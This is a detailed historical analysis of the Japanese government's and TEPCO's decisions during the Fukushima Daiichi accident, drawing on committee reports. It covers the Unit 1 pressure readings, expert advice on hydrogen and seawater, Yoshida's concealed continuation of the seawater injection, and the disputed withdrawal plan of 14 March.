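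The Off-site Center's dedicated data line had failed at 16:43 on the first afternoon, which cut off government videoconferencing and email. Ordinary telephone lines were congested, then stopped working at about noon on 12 March, when the batteries ran out at the local exchange. That left three usable satellite phones. The center could follow events at the plant over TEPCO's video link, but it had no fast way to tell the government what it learned.

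The local headquarters also lacked staff and authority. Only one of the six nearby towns sent anyone, because the others were dealing with the tsunami and evacuating their residents. The health ministry, which was supposed to supply the head of the medical team, sent someone on 21 March. The headquarters could not lawfully instruct towns until the prime minister delegated that power. NISA officials brought a draft of the delegation when they saw Kan on 11 March but did not ask him to approve it. The headquarters asked NISA about the delegation several times, got no clear answer, and decided to act as if it had the power. It moved to the prefectural government's offices on 15 March because supplies were short and radiation was rising.

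The Nuclear Safety Commission was also short of people. It got only four of its 25 outside advisers on the first day. It wanted to send one of its five commissioners to the Off-site Center, but the transport had room for only one person, and a staff member went. One commissioner was out of the country until late on 12 March, and Madarame and his deputy spent much of their time with Kan until about the 15th. For the first day or so, only two commissioners were left to answer everyone else.

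### The pressure in Unit 1

The clearest sign that Unit 1's core had melted came from two readings of its reactor pressure, taken six and a half hours apart. The table lists them with the other readings from that night and shows how Yoshida and his staff interpreted each. The reactor figures exclude atmospheric pressure, which is 0.1 megapascals (MPa), while the containment figures include it.

| Time | Unit 1 | What the site made of it |
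|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:07 | Reactor pressure 6.9 MPa | Far too high for the fire pump the operators had ready |
| 21:19 | Gauge shows water 20 cm above the fuel | The condenser must still be working |
| 21:51 | Radiation rises in the reactor building | Yoshida bans entry but does not suspect the condenser |
| 23:50 | Containment pressure 0.60 MPa, above its limit | Yoshida realises that the condenser has failed |
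| 12 March, about 02:30 | Containment pressure 0.84 MPa | Yoshida reports an abnormal rise to the authorities |
| 02:45 | Reactor pressure 0.8 MPa | Low enough for a fire engine to pump in water |

The water level reading at 21:19 was almost certainly wrong, because heat and pressure had made the gauge unreliable. The reading did a lot of harm, since it seemed to confirm what everyone already believed.

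The reactor pressure really had fallen, but the operators had not lowered it. To do so, they would have had to open relief valves, which needed 120 volts of battery power that no one had connected. The valves also open by themselves at about 7.3 MPa, but they close again as the pressure drops, which would have kept the reactor near 7 MPa, so the steam must have escaped another way. At 02:45 the pressure in the reactor vessel was about 0.9 MPa, including atmospheric pressure, and the containment around it was at 0.84 MPa. These pressures were nearly equal, which means that steam was passing freely between the two. The committee inferred that the core had melted considerably and that the pressure had escaped through openings.

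The site's response centre and head office both had the two readings. People at the site mainly saw a chance to get water into the reactor. The operators had started a diesel fire pump at 20:50, but it could manage only about 0.7 MPa against a reactor at nearly 7 MPa, so no water went in. By 01:48 the pump had stopped, and they could not restart it. A fire engine was just powerful enough to inject water at the new, lower pressure. Workers pumped in the first water at about 04:00 and kept up a steady supply from 05:46, more than 14 hours after the reactor had lost its cooling. Yoshida had presumed since around midnight that the fuel was badly damaged, so the 02:45 reading probably did not surprise him.

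It would have surprised several people in Tokyo. At 03:06, 21 minutes after the second reading, Kaieda, Terasaka and Komori gave a joint press conference to announce the venting. Terasaka had just heard that Unit 2's cooling was running, so he expected TEPCO to vent Unit 1 first. Komori did not know that and still thought Unit 1's condenser was working, so he expected to vent Unit 2. They discovered the disagreement just before they went in. None of them had firm evidence either way, so they agreed to announce venting without saying which reactor. Reporters pressed Komori on which one it would be, and he became confused.

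Komori had been running TEPCO's response that night, and he still believed something that Yoshida had stopped believing three hours earlier. The head of NISA had a better idea of which reactor was in trouble, even though the agency got most of its information from TEPCO's head office.

This confusion made the government's first announcement about venting nearly useless to people living near the plant. It may also have had a more serious effect, delaying the extension of the evacuation from 3 km to 10 km until 05:44. A minister who had seen both pressure readings, and had someone there to explain that the core had probably melted, would have had a reason to act up to three hours sooner, though we can only guess whether he would have.

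### Whether the facts were missing or only stuck

TEPCO's defence is strongest for the first evening. Nobody knew the water level in Unit 2 until about 22:00, and nobody confirmed until 02:55 the next morning that its cooling was running. Even a perfect telephone line to Kan would not have got him either fact sooner. For Unit 1, he would mostly have heard sooner TEPCO's mistaken belief that the condenser was working.

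But TEPCO also had facts that evening that it did not understand. It knew that Unit 1 had lost all power, that the water was falling, and that a team sent to check the condenser's tank had turned back at about 17:50 because of radiation at the door. When the committee asked TEPCO people what containment isolation valves do when the power fails, they all answered, "I think they will close." So they knew enough to work out that the condenser had stopped. Yoshida told the committee that he had been too busy with each new piece of information to go back over the earlier ones. This is believable, since he had six reactors to look after, and the committee accepted that the mistake was easier to see in hindsight. Head office has less excuse, because its job was to stand back and assess the evidence.

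With the video link, NISA's engineers might have spotted the mistake, but the inspectors in the next room had much the same opportunity and asked no questions.

From about midnight, the committee's view fits the events better. Staff at the site now understood roughly how bad Unit 1's condition was, and by 02:55 they knew that Unit 2 still had cooling, but Komori went into the press conference knowing neither fact. The explosion that afternoon was the clearest case, because it needed no interpretation and TEPCO only had to tell its own representative in Kan's building.

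It is less clear whether the prime minister's office lacked facts about the venting of Unit 1. The Diet commission could not confirm that NISA had passed on TEPCO's news of the preparations. The government committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* says that people in the office did hear about them but did not grasp how difficult the work was. Workers had to find valves in a dark, radioactive building and open them by hand while aftershocks continued. Many people in Tokyo were frustrated by the delay, and some suspected the plant's staff of hesitating, but the committee found no evidence of this. If the committee is right about what reached the prime minister's office, the ministers knew about the preparations but misjudged the site because nobody had explained why the work was so slow.

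## What the experts said about hydrogen and seawater

Some of what Kan was told would have been flawed even with better communication with the plant. On 12 March he asked whether hydrogen could explode and whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the chain reaction. An expert could have explained both dangers largely from general knowledge. Madarame answered the hydrogen question firmly and was wrong. By his own account, he told Kan something true about the chain reaction, but it gave Kan almost no help in deciding what to do.

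### How hydrogen got into the reactor buildings

Reactor fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy. Engineers chose zirconium because it absorbs very few neutrons and resists corrosion in hot water. It copes much less well with very hot steam. Above roughly 1,000°C, the metal rapidly takes the oxygen out of the steam and leaves the hydrogen:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

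The reaction between zirconium and steam gives off heat, which warms the remaining metal and speeds up the reaction. Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 grams of hydrogen, which fills roughly half a cubic metre at room temperature and pressure. A reactor core contains tens of tonnes of zirconium.

Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn. While the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, TEPCO kept their containment vessels filled with nitrogen, which left almost no oxygen inside. This precaution worked, in that none of the explosions happened inside a containment vessel. But it did not protect against hydrogen that leaked into the surrounding reactor building, which contained ordinary air. Hydrogen can burn in air once it makes up about 4% of the mixture.

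By about 02:30 on 12 March, the pressure in Unit 1's containment vessel was well above the design limit. According to Facts and Details, a website that compiles press reports, hydrogen likely leaked out through the silicone rubber seals around the vessel's lid and doors, which heat had damaged.

### What Madarame told Kan about hydrogen

According to the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* of 10 June 2011, as reproduced by Facts and Details, Madarame told Kan before the Unit 1 explosion, "The containment vessel has been refilled with nitrogen, so a hydrogen explosion won't happen." Kan accepted this. Hosono told the newspaper that no expert had predicted an explosion in the reactor building.

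Madarame was repeating what most of his profession believed. In 2002 TEPCO and five other power companies had written in a report on severe accidents that there was no need to consider a hydrogen explosion. NISA had also assumed in its safety reviews that hydrogen would not explode in the building, and did not ask what the operator would do if it did. Tomoho Yamada, the head of its licensing division, explained that the design was supposed to keep hydrogen from leaking out of the containment.

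There had been some reasons for doubt. Units 1 to 5 used the Mark I containment, a small, early American design that US regulators had considered banning in the 1970s. In the 1980s Harold Denton, a senior American regulator, argued that a Mark I reactor had a 90% chance of an explosion if its fuel melted. A former senior TEPCO official also said he had sensed a risk because hydrogen builds up easily in a small vessel. These warnings were mostly about the containment rather than the building around it, but they should have made an expert hesitate before promising a prime minister that nothing would explode.

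The assumption lasted for some time after the explosion. Police in Fukushima reported the blast almost immediately, and the message reached the crisis centre under Kan's office. Officials from NISA and TEPCO refused to believe the report, and some kept repeating that it was impossible. The government took five hours to acknowledge that hydrogen had exploded.

A correct answer from Madarame might not have prevented the explosion at Unit 1. Workers would have had to make a hole in a dark, radioactive building to let the hydrogen out. On the afternoon of 13 March, TEPCO staff discussed how to do this at other units. One suggested dropping something on the roof from a helicopter, and another suggested asking the military to shoot off a panel. Unit 3 exploded the next morning before anyone had done either. Unit 2 probably escaped a hydrogen explosion because the blast at Unit 1 had knocked open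 a panel in Unit 2's wall. But a warning on the morning of the 12th would have given Yoshida a reason to keep workers away from the Unit 1 building when he could, and the government a reason to prepare an announcement.

There is little evidence that the hydrogen mistake made Kan distrust Madarame, though that would have been natural. Kan was not fully convinced when Madarame gave him another reassurance, about seawater, within a few hours of the explosion. But the government committee gave two examples of the ministers' "strong distrust" of officials in the final report's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, and neither was the hydrogen mistake. They were the questions before the emergency declaration and the discussion about seawater. On both occasions the ministers thought that officials lacked technical knowledge, sat in silence, or gave vague explanations.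 The advisers' vagueness may have damaged their standing as much as their errors did.

They did little to recover it when Unit 3 exploded on 14 March. Kimura writes in *The Prometheus Trap / 5 days in the Prime Minister's Office*, a reconstruction for the *Asahi Shimbun*, that Kan gathered his ministers and advisers, including Madarame, half an hour after the explosion and asked what was going on. Nobody had an answer, although TEPCO's staff had spent part of the previous afternoon discussing how to prevent such an explosion.

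### Seawater at Unit 1

Seawater can ruin a reactor, so a company that uses it is probably giving up on running the unit again. Critics accused TEPCO of delaying its use for this reason. TEPCO replied in *The Decision to Inject Seawater* that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only choice once the fresh water had run out.

The events at Unit 1 support TEPCO on this point. At about noon on 12 March, Yoshida decided to switch to seawater when the fresh water ran out, and President Shimizu approved. Komori and Muto heard the decision over the video link. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, nobody objected, and Takekuro and Madarame assumed that seawater would come next.

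The fresh water ran out at 14:53, after workers had pumped about 80 tonnes into Unit 1. The tsunami had left a large pool of seawater in a pit in front of Unit 3's turbine building, and workers lined up three fire engines to pump it to Unit 1. They had almost finished by 15:30. Six minutes later, Unit 1's reactor building exploded, and the debris tore their hoses and damaged a power cable that other workers had just connected. The cable was meant to power a separate system designed to inject a neutron-absorbing boron solution into the reactor. The explosion that Madarame had ruled out therefore delayed water injection into Unit 1 by about three and a half hours.

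Yoshida ordered the work to restart at about 17:20. The table combines the government committee's times with those in TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*.

| Time, 12 March | At the plant | In Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| 17:55 | | Kaieda orders TEPCO to fill Unit 1 with seawater |
| About 18:05 | Staff learn of the order | Head office learns of the order |
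| Early evening | Workers replace the hoses | Kan and his advisers discuss seawater, then break until about 19:30 |
| 19:04 | Seawater injection starts | |
| 19:06 | | TEPCO informs NISA |
| By about 19:15 | | NISA informs the crisis centre in the basement, but the news does not reach Kan |
| About 19:25 | Takekuro telephones; Yoshida orders a stop but secretly keeps the water flowing | Head office agrees to suspend the injection |
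| 19:27 | | NISA hears that the injection has stopped |
| After about 19:30 | | The meeting resumes and Kan soon approves the injection |
| 20:20 | Yoshida publicly orders a restart | |
| 20:45 | Staff decide to add boric acid | |

Kan began the discussion in his office by asking what seawater might do to the reactor. Madarame and Takekuro both said that getting water in had to come first, even if it was seawater. Kan then asked Madarame about recriticality, the chain reaction restarting in fuel that had been shut down. In the committee's interim account, Madarame replied that they did not need to worry about it so much.

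Someone asked how soon they had to decide. Takekuro knew the explosion had damaged the hoses, so he said there was no rush and the preparations might take another hour or two. The group took a break, and a METI official divided up Kan's remaining questions. Takekuro had to find out whether TEPCO had pumps for the seawater, whether the pipes were damaged, and whether the reactor would still be controllable afterwards.

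Takekuro telephoned Yoshida to get the answers, and Yoshida told him that the seawater was already going in. Takekuro asked him to stop because the prime minister's office was still discussing it. Takekuro planned to tell Kan that the water so far had been a test of the equipment, but he never had to, because Kan approved the injection soon after the meeting resumed.

Kan had not told anyone to stop the seawater injection, and he did not know it had started. People in the basement of his building had known for at least ten minutes. Takekuro acted on his own reading of the situation, and TEPCO says he expected to negotiate an approval and thought the pause would be short. Yoshida consulted head office and Muto, who told him they could not continue without the prime minister's approval.

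But Kaieda had already ordered the injection an hour and a half earlier, using his powers under the reactor regulation law, and TEPCO had known of the order since about 18:05. Neither the company nor the committee describes anyone mentioning it when Takekuro called. If head office had taken the minister's order at face value, it could have told Takekuro that TEPCO was following a government instruction.

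### Yoshida's public order

Yoshida worried that if he stopped the water, nobody could say when he could restart it, and the reactor would get worse in the meantime. He called over the person in charge of the injection and said quietly, so that the video link would not pick it up, that he was about to order a stop but the water was to keep flowing. Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear.

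Only a handful of people knew that the seawater injection had never stopped. Head office, Muto at the Off-site Center and most of the people in Yoshida's room believed it had. At 20:20, after head office passed on Kan's approval, Yoshida ordered his staff to resume it.

The Japan Times reported that some people criticised Yoshida for acting alone, while others credited him with keeping the accident from getting worse. He was almost certainly right to keep injecting water. Unit 1 had already gone more than four hours without any, and obeying would have added another 55 minutes. Calling his decision "disobedience" also understates his authority to make it, because TEPCO's plan left such decisions to the site superintendent and the minister's order was still in force.

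The secrecy is harder to defend. For almost an hour, head office and NISA wrongly believed that no water was going into Unit 1, the most badly damaged reactor. If something had gone wrong there in that hour, engineers in Tokyo would have tried to diagnose the problem from a false assumption. Yoshida could have refused openly, although he might then have spent the next hour arguing on the telephone, or received a direct order that he could not get around. His method was safe only if he was right, because his superiors could not correct a decision they did not know about.

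### The conflicting accounts of May 2011

The public first heard about the supposed interruption more than two months later, on 21 May 2011, when TEPCO, still believing that it had happened, announced that it had stopped the seawater for 55 minutes. The press reported that Kan had ordered the halt after Madarame warned him of recriticality, according to The Japan Times, and some suggested that the halt had made the accident worse.

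In its first statement, the government also blamed Madarame for the suspension, saying he had pointed out that seawater could carry a risk of recriticality. Madarame was angry, and said on 22 May that as an expert he was unlikely to have said such a thing. Late that day the government corrected its statement to say he had only indicated that the possibility was "not zero".

The next day, opposition leader Sadakazu Tanigaki questioned Kan in the Diet, according to Kyodo News' *Kan denies having instructed TEPCO to stop seawater injection* (2011). Kan said that he had asked the Nuclear Safety Commission and TEPCO to look into recriticality, but that nobody had told him the injection had begun, so he could not have told anyone to stop it. Madarame confirmed that he had told Kan the possibility was not zero when Kan asked whether they should be concerned.

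The Japan Times reported on 26 May that TEPCO had reversed itself and now said the seawater injection had never stopped. The government and the opposition had spent five days arguing about who caused an interruption that had not happened.

In its interim report, the government committee attributed the request to Takekuro, confirmed that the water had kept flowing, and found that Kan had not known it had started. The committee was less certain about what Madarame had said, and called its account of the meeting tentative because it had not yet interviewed Kan. Madarame may have said both "we don't need to worry so much" and "not zero". Both are reasonable descriptions of a small probability, but only the first gives a prime minister any idea of what to do.

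### Could seawater restart the chain reaction?

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits causes, on average, *k* more to split. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Water raises *k* in a reactor like Unit 1 because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium much more readily. Control rods lower *k* by absorbing neutrons, and the rods had gone into the core within moments of the earthquake.

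Kan's question was sensible, because control rods can melt at a lower temperature than the fuel. In an overheated core, the absorbing material may therefore run down to the bottom while some of the fuel is still standing. The core stays shut down while it is dry, because there is no water to slow the neutrons, but adding water could raise *k* above 1. This is less likely once the fuel has melted into a lump, because water can't get between the pieces. The answer therefore depended on the condition of the core, which nobody could see.

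Recriticality would have produced more heat and radioactive material, and a burst of radiation that might have endangered workers nearby. The heat would have boiled away some of the water, which tends to slow the reaction. Recriticality would not have turned the reactor into an atomic bomb, but it would have been a serious setback for people already struggling to cool the reactor.

Switching to seawater gave Prime Minister Kan no new reason to worry about recriticality, the restart of a nuclear chain reaction. Workers had already pumped about 80 tonnes of fresh water into Unit 1, and seawater is somewhat worse than fresh water at sustaining a chain reaction because its chlorine absorbs neutrons. In the committee's account of the meeting, nobody told Kan this.

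The staff could also easily reduce the risk by adding boric acid to the water. About a fifth of natural boron is boron-10, which is extremely good at absorbing slow neutrons and then splits into lithium and helium without releasing new neutrons. Boric acid dissolves in water, so it goes wherever the water goes, including places that a control rod no longer reaches. At 20:45, the staff decided to add some from the plant's stock to the pit from which the fire engines were pumping.

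### What an adviser could have said instead

"Not zero" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. Kan needed to know whether the chance was large enough to justify leaving the reactor without water. An adviser can roughly estimate this by comparing two losses.

Let *p* be the extra chance of recriticality from injecting now instead of waiting, *R* the harm if it happens, and *D* the harm from the delay. Injecting now is the better choice if

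*p* × *R* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D* / *R*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an hour's delay does 1 unit of harm and that recriticality would do 20. The threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An adviser who puts the chance at 1% should recommend injecting, because the expected harm from recriticality is 0.2 units and the harm from waiting is 1. If recriticality were 200 times as bad as the delay, the threshold would drop to 0.5%, and the same adviser should recommend waiting.

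No one in the room could have given precise values for any of these. TEPCO later estimated that most of Unit 1's fuel had already melted by that morning, so another hour without water may have done less harm than it would have earlier. But workers were going to have to put water into Unit 1 sooner or later, which greatly favours injecting. Waiting an hour and then pumping in the same seawater would have postponed the risk of recriticality without removing it, so *p* would have been close to zero. Waiting made sense only if someone used the time to make the injection safer, for instance by fetching boric acid, and even then workers could have started pumping and added the acid when it arrived.

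An adviser could have told Kan in a few sentences, without any readings from the plant, that recriticality was unlikely, that seawater posed no more risk of it than the fresh water already in the reactor, and that leaving the fuel dry was certain to do harm, and so seawater injection should start immediately, with boric acid added as soon as possible.

Advisers and politicians elsewhere also have trouble with small probabilities. Suzuki, writing about Japan's response to COVID-19 nine years later, lists "an aversion to stochastic risk" among its failings. Politicians who may later be blamed for accepting any risk have good reason to want to hear "zero", but careful scientists will rarely say it. In May 2011, the government attributed a decision to a remark about a small probability, which suggests that Madarame had reason to choose his words carefully.

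### How much of this was Madarame's fault

Several facts count in Madarame's favor. He was answering on the spot, without his staff, for a commission that was meant to advise as a body. TEPCO ran the reactor, and nobody knew its condition. He had also flown to the plant and back with Kan that morning. Almost any other Japanese expert would probably have given the same answer about hydrogen. He rightly told Kan to inject seawater, and he had no part in Takekuro's request to stop.

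The main criticism of him concerns how he answered. Although he could not have known the state of the core, he could have known that the reactor building was full of air, and he could have asked whether a containment vessel above its pressure limit was still holding its gas. "It won't happen inside the containment" would have been accurate, but he left out the last three words and so gave an assurance about the whole plant. He also apparently left Kan unsure about recriticality, which a nuclear engineer could have explained in a minute, and nobody describes him mentioning boric acid.

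Madarame's answer about seawater is harder to excuse than his mistake about hydrogen. The regulator and the industry shared his gap in knowledge about hydrogen, but with seawater he seems to have known what Kan should do and not to have explained why. Takekuro still bears more of the blame for the attempt to stop the injection. He told Kan's group that there was no hurry, and when he learned that the injection had already begun, he tried to stop it instead of going back to tell them.

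## Whether the prime minister's intervention helped or harmed

Takekuro had no order from Kan when he asked Yoshida to stop injecting seawater, but TEPCO's head office told Yoshida he had to comply. The harm Kan's group could do to the reactors depended on how often this happened. People in Tokyo could change what workers did by giving an order, making a suggestion, or still being in discussion.

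In *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, part of its final report, the government committee described how Takekuro and a TEPCO department head telephoned suggestions to head office or to Yoshida, such as which reactor should get water first. Yoshida had usually reached a similar conclusion already and had acted on it or was about to. But on several occasions the advice conflicted with what he and head office thought necessary, and they gave way. The committee cited three: using seawater at Unit 1, using fresh water at Unit 3, and lowering the pressure in Unit 2.

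Advice made a difference only when Yoshida disagreed with it. That pattern is worrying, but Yoshida could be wrong too, so each case needs to be considered separately. At Unit 1 he only pretended to comply, which leaves two cases in which the group changed what workers did.

By about 13 March, the group's meetings included, besides politicians, the deputy chair of the Nuclear Safety Commission, engineers from the companies that had built the reactors, and staff of the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government technical body. Some of what Yoshida received as the view of the prime minister's office, with the prime minister's authority, may have been an engineer's opinion.

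### Unit 1 and the flight to the plant

The best-known charge against Kan is that he delayed venting at Unit 1 by flying to the plant on the morning of 12 March. The times below come from *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*.

| Time, 12 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:06 | Yoshida orders his staff to hurry the preparations for venting |
| About 01:30 | TEPCO's president has approved; Takekuro and Komori seek the government's consent |
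| 03:06 | Kaieda, Terasaka and Komori announce the venting |
| 06:50 | Kaieda issues a legal order to vent |
| 07:11 to 08:04 | Kan is at the plant |
| 09:04 | The first two operators enter the reactor building |
| About 09:30 | A second pair turns back because of radiation |
| About 14:00 | Workers start a portable air compressor |
| About 14:30 | Pressure in the containment vessel begins to fall |

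Kan did not delay the decision to vent. He and Kaieda already understood from Madarame, Takekuro and NISA's Hiraoka that the containment vessel might break if it was not vented, and they agreed to the venting. Head office then told the site to wait until after the press conference, but this did not delay the venting because the site was still far from ready.

The work was slow because the procedure relied on opening the valves from the control room, which was impossible without power. Operators had to work out which valves they needed, where these were, and whether anyone could turn them by hand. Staff searched for drawings in an administration building that was off limits after the earthquake. They also tried to reach a contractor who knew the valves, but got through only around dawn. Staff calculated that a worker could spend at most about 17 minutes in the worst radiation expected before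 reaching the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts. There were 21 aftershocks between midnight and 04:30.

Kaieda's legal order could not speed up this work. He issued it almost seven hours after Yoshida's own order, when Yoshida's staff were already trying to do what it required.

Kan had started planning the trip at about 02:00, and he went even though Edano warned him that he might be criticized politically. Yoshida heard about the visit from head office over the video link while he was directing the preparations. He did not think he could spare any senior staff, so he received the prime minister himself. Kan told him to speed up the venting, and Yoshida said he would start by about 09:00.

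TEPCO did not blame Kan for the delay in venting, though it had a strong motive to do so. It wrote in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) that preparations had continued during his visit, which therefore "did not directly delay venting operations". It also noted that the visit had taken up the time of Yoshida and of directors from the Off-site Center.

This defence has one weak point. According to the committee, Yoshida asked the operators to go into the reactor building only after his meeting with Kan had ended, at about 08:03. He might have asked them earlier if Kan had stayed in Tokyo, but they would probably still have had to wait for the town of Okuma to be evacuated. At 08:27 site staff learned that some residents had not yet left. When they told prefectural officials about the plan to vent at 09:00, both sides agreed to wait until everyone was out. At 09:02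 site staff wrongly believed that the evacuation was complete and told the operators to start.

The shift team had picked only senior members for the job because of the radiation dose they were likely to receive. The first pair opened one valve by a quarter, as the procedure required, and one of them received 25 millisieverts in a little over ten minutes. The second pair set out for a valve in the basement but turned back when they realised they might exceed the dose limit. After that, the best hope was to open a different valve with compressed air, but the plant had no suitable portable compressor. At about 12:30 staff found one in a contractor's office on the site, along with a fitting that one of the contractor's employees altered to connect the compressor.

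If the prime minister's visit stopped work at the site for all of its 53 minutes and pushed everything afterwards back by the same amount, Unit 1 would have vented at about 13:40 without it, instead of 14:30. That is roughly the most time the visit could have lost, and the true figure is probably close to zero. Finding and connecting a compressor took about four and a half hours. The committee blamed the delay on poor preparation and on the site's mistaken belief that Unit 1 still had cooling.

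The trip had other drawbacks. Kan took Madarame with him, so for at least two hours both the head of the emergency headquarters and his chief technical adviser were away from Tokyo. At 07:45, during the visit, Kan also had to declare a second nuclear emergency, at Fukushima Daini. But he heard first-hand how hard the work was, which the ministers in Tokyo had not understood, and he met the man whose judgement he most needed to rely on.

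### Fresh water at Unit 3

On 13 March the group's advice probably did some harm. Operators had shut down Unit 3's last working cooling system at 02:42 that morning, and the pressure in the reactor soon rose too high for a fire engine to pump water in. Workers needed batteries to open a relief valve and lower the pressure. The batteries they had collected earlier had gone to Units 1 and 2, so staff took more from their own cars. According to TEPCO, they opened a valve at 09:08.

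Yoshida had intended to pump seawater into Unit 3, but he followed advice from the prime minister's office to use fresh water. At 09:25 a fire engine began pumping in fresh water with boric acid from one of the plant's fire tanks, and an hour later Yoshida ordered preparations for seawater. The fresh water ran out at 12:20 and seawater injection started at 13:12, so Unit 3 got no water for 52 minutes. Its fuel had begun to melt less than two hours before the fresh water ran out.

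The advice probably did not delay the first injection of water, because no water could go in until the pressure came down. But the gap in injection during the later switch to seawater was predictable, because Unit 1's fresh water had run out the afternoon before and the switch there had also left the reactor without water. Fresh water is less likely to ruin a reactor, but that advantage mattered very little after more than six hours without cooling.

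Those six hours did far more damage than the 52 minutes, and nobody in Tokyo caused them. The operators switched off the cooling system because they feared it would break down and expected to be able to open a relief valve and use a fire pump instead. They discussed this with a few colleagues in the site's response centre, but those colleagues did not tell their section chief, and Yoshida did not know that the system was going to stop.

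### The order of work at Unit 2

Yoshida prepared for the loss of Unit 2's cooling more than a day before it happened. At 12:05 on 13 March, he ordered his staff to set up a seawater line. They finished it, but the explosion at Unit 3 on the morning of 14 March wrecked the hoses and a fire engine. The blast also knocked out the circuit holding open a valve on Unit 2's vent line. Workers had connected a new hose line by 14:43.

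They then had to choose whether to vent the containment vessel or lower the pressure in the reactor first. Opening a relief valve lowers the reactor's pressure by sending steam into a large chamber of water that forms part of the containment, where the steam normally condenses. By that afternoon the water was so hot that much of the steam might not condense, which would raise the pressure in the containment vessel. Site staff therefore planned to have the vent ready before they opened a relief valve. The argument for lowering the reactor's pressure first was that a fire engine could not pump water into the reactor while its pressure was high, and the water level was already falling.

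The prime minister's office advised lowering the reactor pressure and starting to pump without waiting for the vent. At about 16:20 Yoshida changed his plan and did so, while his staff kept working on the vent. The government committee treats this as a case of the office's advice prevailing. TEPCO attributes the change to the vent valve, which site staff had just found would take time to open, and does not mention any advice. Both accounts may be true, in which case the office was pushing Yoshida towards a decision he would soon have had to make anyway because of the stuck valve.

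Workers began trying to open the relief valves at 16:34, but the batteries were too weak, and the pressure did not start to fall until about 18:00. Letting out steam also removes water from the reactor, so the pumps should be running by then. According to Kimura, the fuel was completely exposed at 18:22. Because of the radiation, staff could only check on the fire engine in shifts, and at 19:20 they found it had run out of fuel. Water did not enter the reactor until 19:54.

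The advice not to vent first was probably correct, and the empty fuel tank did more harm than the change of plan. The vent Yoshida had planned to use never worked. It contained a metal disc that was meant to burst at a certain pressure, and the pressure in the water chamber stayed too low to burst it, even as the pressure in the rest of the containment vessel rose. Shortly before midnight the site decided to vent from the rest of the vessel instead. This would have released far more radioactivity, because the gas would not have bubbled through the water first, which removes more than 99% of its iodine. Workers opened the valve at 00:02 on 15 March and found it closed again a few minutes later. If Yoshida had insisted on venting first, Unit 2 might still have been without water at midnight.

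### The night of 14 March

Kan's defenders give him the most credit for refusing to let TEPCO abandon the plant, but there may have been no plan to abandon it.

As Unit 2 got worse on the evening of 14 March, Yoshida began to think that everyone not needed to control the reactors should leave. He later told the government committee that he had meant to send away office staff and contractors, depending on the situation, and keep the operators, the recovery team and the plant's own fire brigade. Muto passed Yoshida's view on to Shimizu, TEPCO's president, who telephoned Terasaka, Kaieda and Edano. Shimizu said that Unit 2 was in a grave condition and that TEPCO might have to evacuate if it got worse, and asked for their approval. He did not clearly say that anyone would stay.

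Terasaka understood him to mean some of the workers. Kaieda and Edano thought he meant all of them.

The misunderstanding was hard to clear up because the ministers did not want to talk to Shimizu. Kimura describes him calling Kaieda's secretary repeatedly, at times every few seconds. When one call came in, Kaieda said there was no need to take it because he had already refused. Manabu Terata, a special adviser to Kan, persuaded him to answer in case there was a misunderstanding. Kaieda then told Shimizu to "hold down the fort", which did not clear up the misunderstanding. Another of Kan's aides recalled that Hosono had refused to take a call from TEPCO.

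Soon after midnight Hosono handed Edano a telephone with Yoshida on the line. Edano asked Yoshida whether he really had to pull out. Yoshida replied, "No, we don't, sir," and said they would do their best. Edano decided that head office was out of touch with its own plant. This was a reasonable guess, but he could also have concluded that he had misunderstood Shimizu. The group went on discussing a total withdrawal for about three more hours.

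Takekuro might have been able to explain, but he had gone to a nearby hotel just after midnight to shower and nap. His phone was beside his pillow, but nobody called him, and he slept until morning. The group discussing whether workers should stay also had no clear picture of Unit 2, the reactor it was worried about. It did not know that between about 01:00 and 02:00 the pressure there was low enough for water to go in, and that workers were trying to lower it further.

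Some of the ministers and aides began to waver. Tetsuro Fukuyama, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, recalled that they had all started to think an evacuation might be unavoidable, because they feared for the workers' lives. At about 03:00 they woke Kan, who immediately said that evacuation was out of the question. He sent for Shimizu and at about 04:00 asked him whether TEPCO intended to withdraw. Shimizu answered, "That's not what we're thinking."

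Kan went to TEPCO's head office anyway. At about 05:30 he told executives and staff that evacuation was not an option when Japan's survival was at stake, and that the company would collapse if it left the plant. About half an hour later there was an explosion at the plant, and the pressure reading for Unit 2's water chamber dropped to zero. At around 06:30 Shimizu ordered everyone out except the people needed for the recovery work. According to TEPCO, about 650 people left and about 70 stayed, which was roughly what Yoshida had planned the night before.

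### What TEPCO had intended

The committee checked recordings of TEPCO's video conferences to see whether the company had considered withdrawing everyone from the site, and found some remarks suggesting it had. At about 19:55 on 14 March, Akio Takahashi, a senior TEPCO official, asked Muto when "all the people" would be evacuated. At 20:20, Shimizu said that they had not yet decided on the "final evacuation". Several people from the prime minister's office also told the committee that a company president would not have telephoned ministers himself about evacuating only some of his workers.

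Much of the talk in the recordings also makes little sense if everyone was about to leave. Until about 03:00, people at head office and the plant were asking for more electrical engineers, arranging fire engines, and planning to connect a power cable on 16 March. Takahashi explained that by "all" he had meant everybody who was not working on the reactors. Terasaka's understanding of his call with Shimizu also fits this, since Shimizu had no obvious reason to tell the regulator and the ministers different things. The committee also thought there was an ordinary explanation for the calls. Shimizu may have wanted to be seen to consult Kan and Edano, who had reprimanded him on 12 and 13 March for being slow to inform them.

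In *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, the committee could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a total withdrawal or establish exactly what Shimizu had told the two ministers. The Diet commission concluded that TEPCO had never decided to withdraw everyone, so Kan had not prevented a total withdrawal. The independent commission gave Kan credit for his refusal but did not determine what TEPCO had intended.

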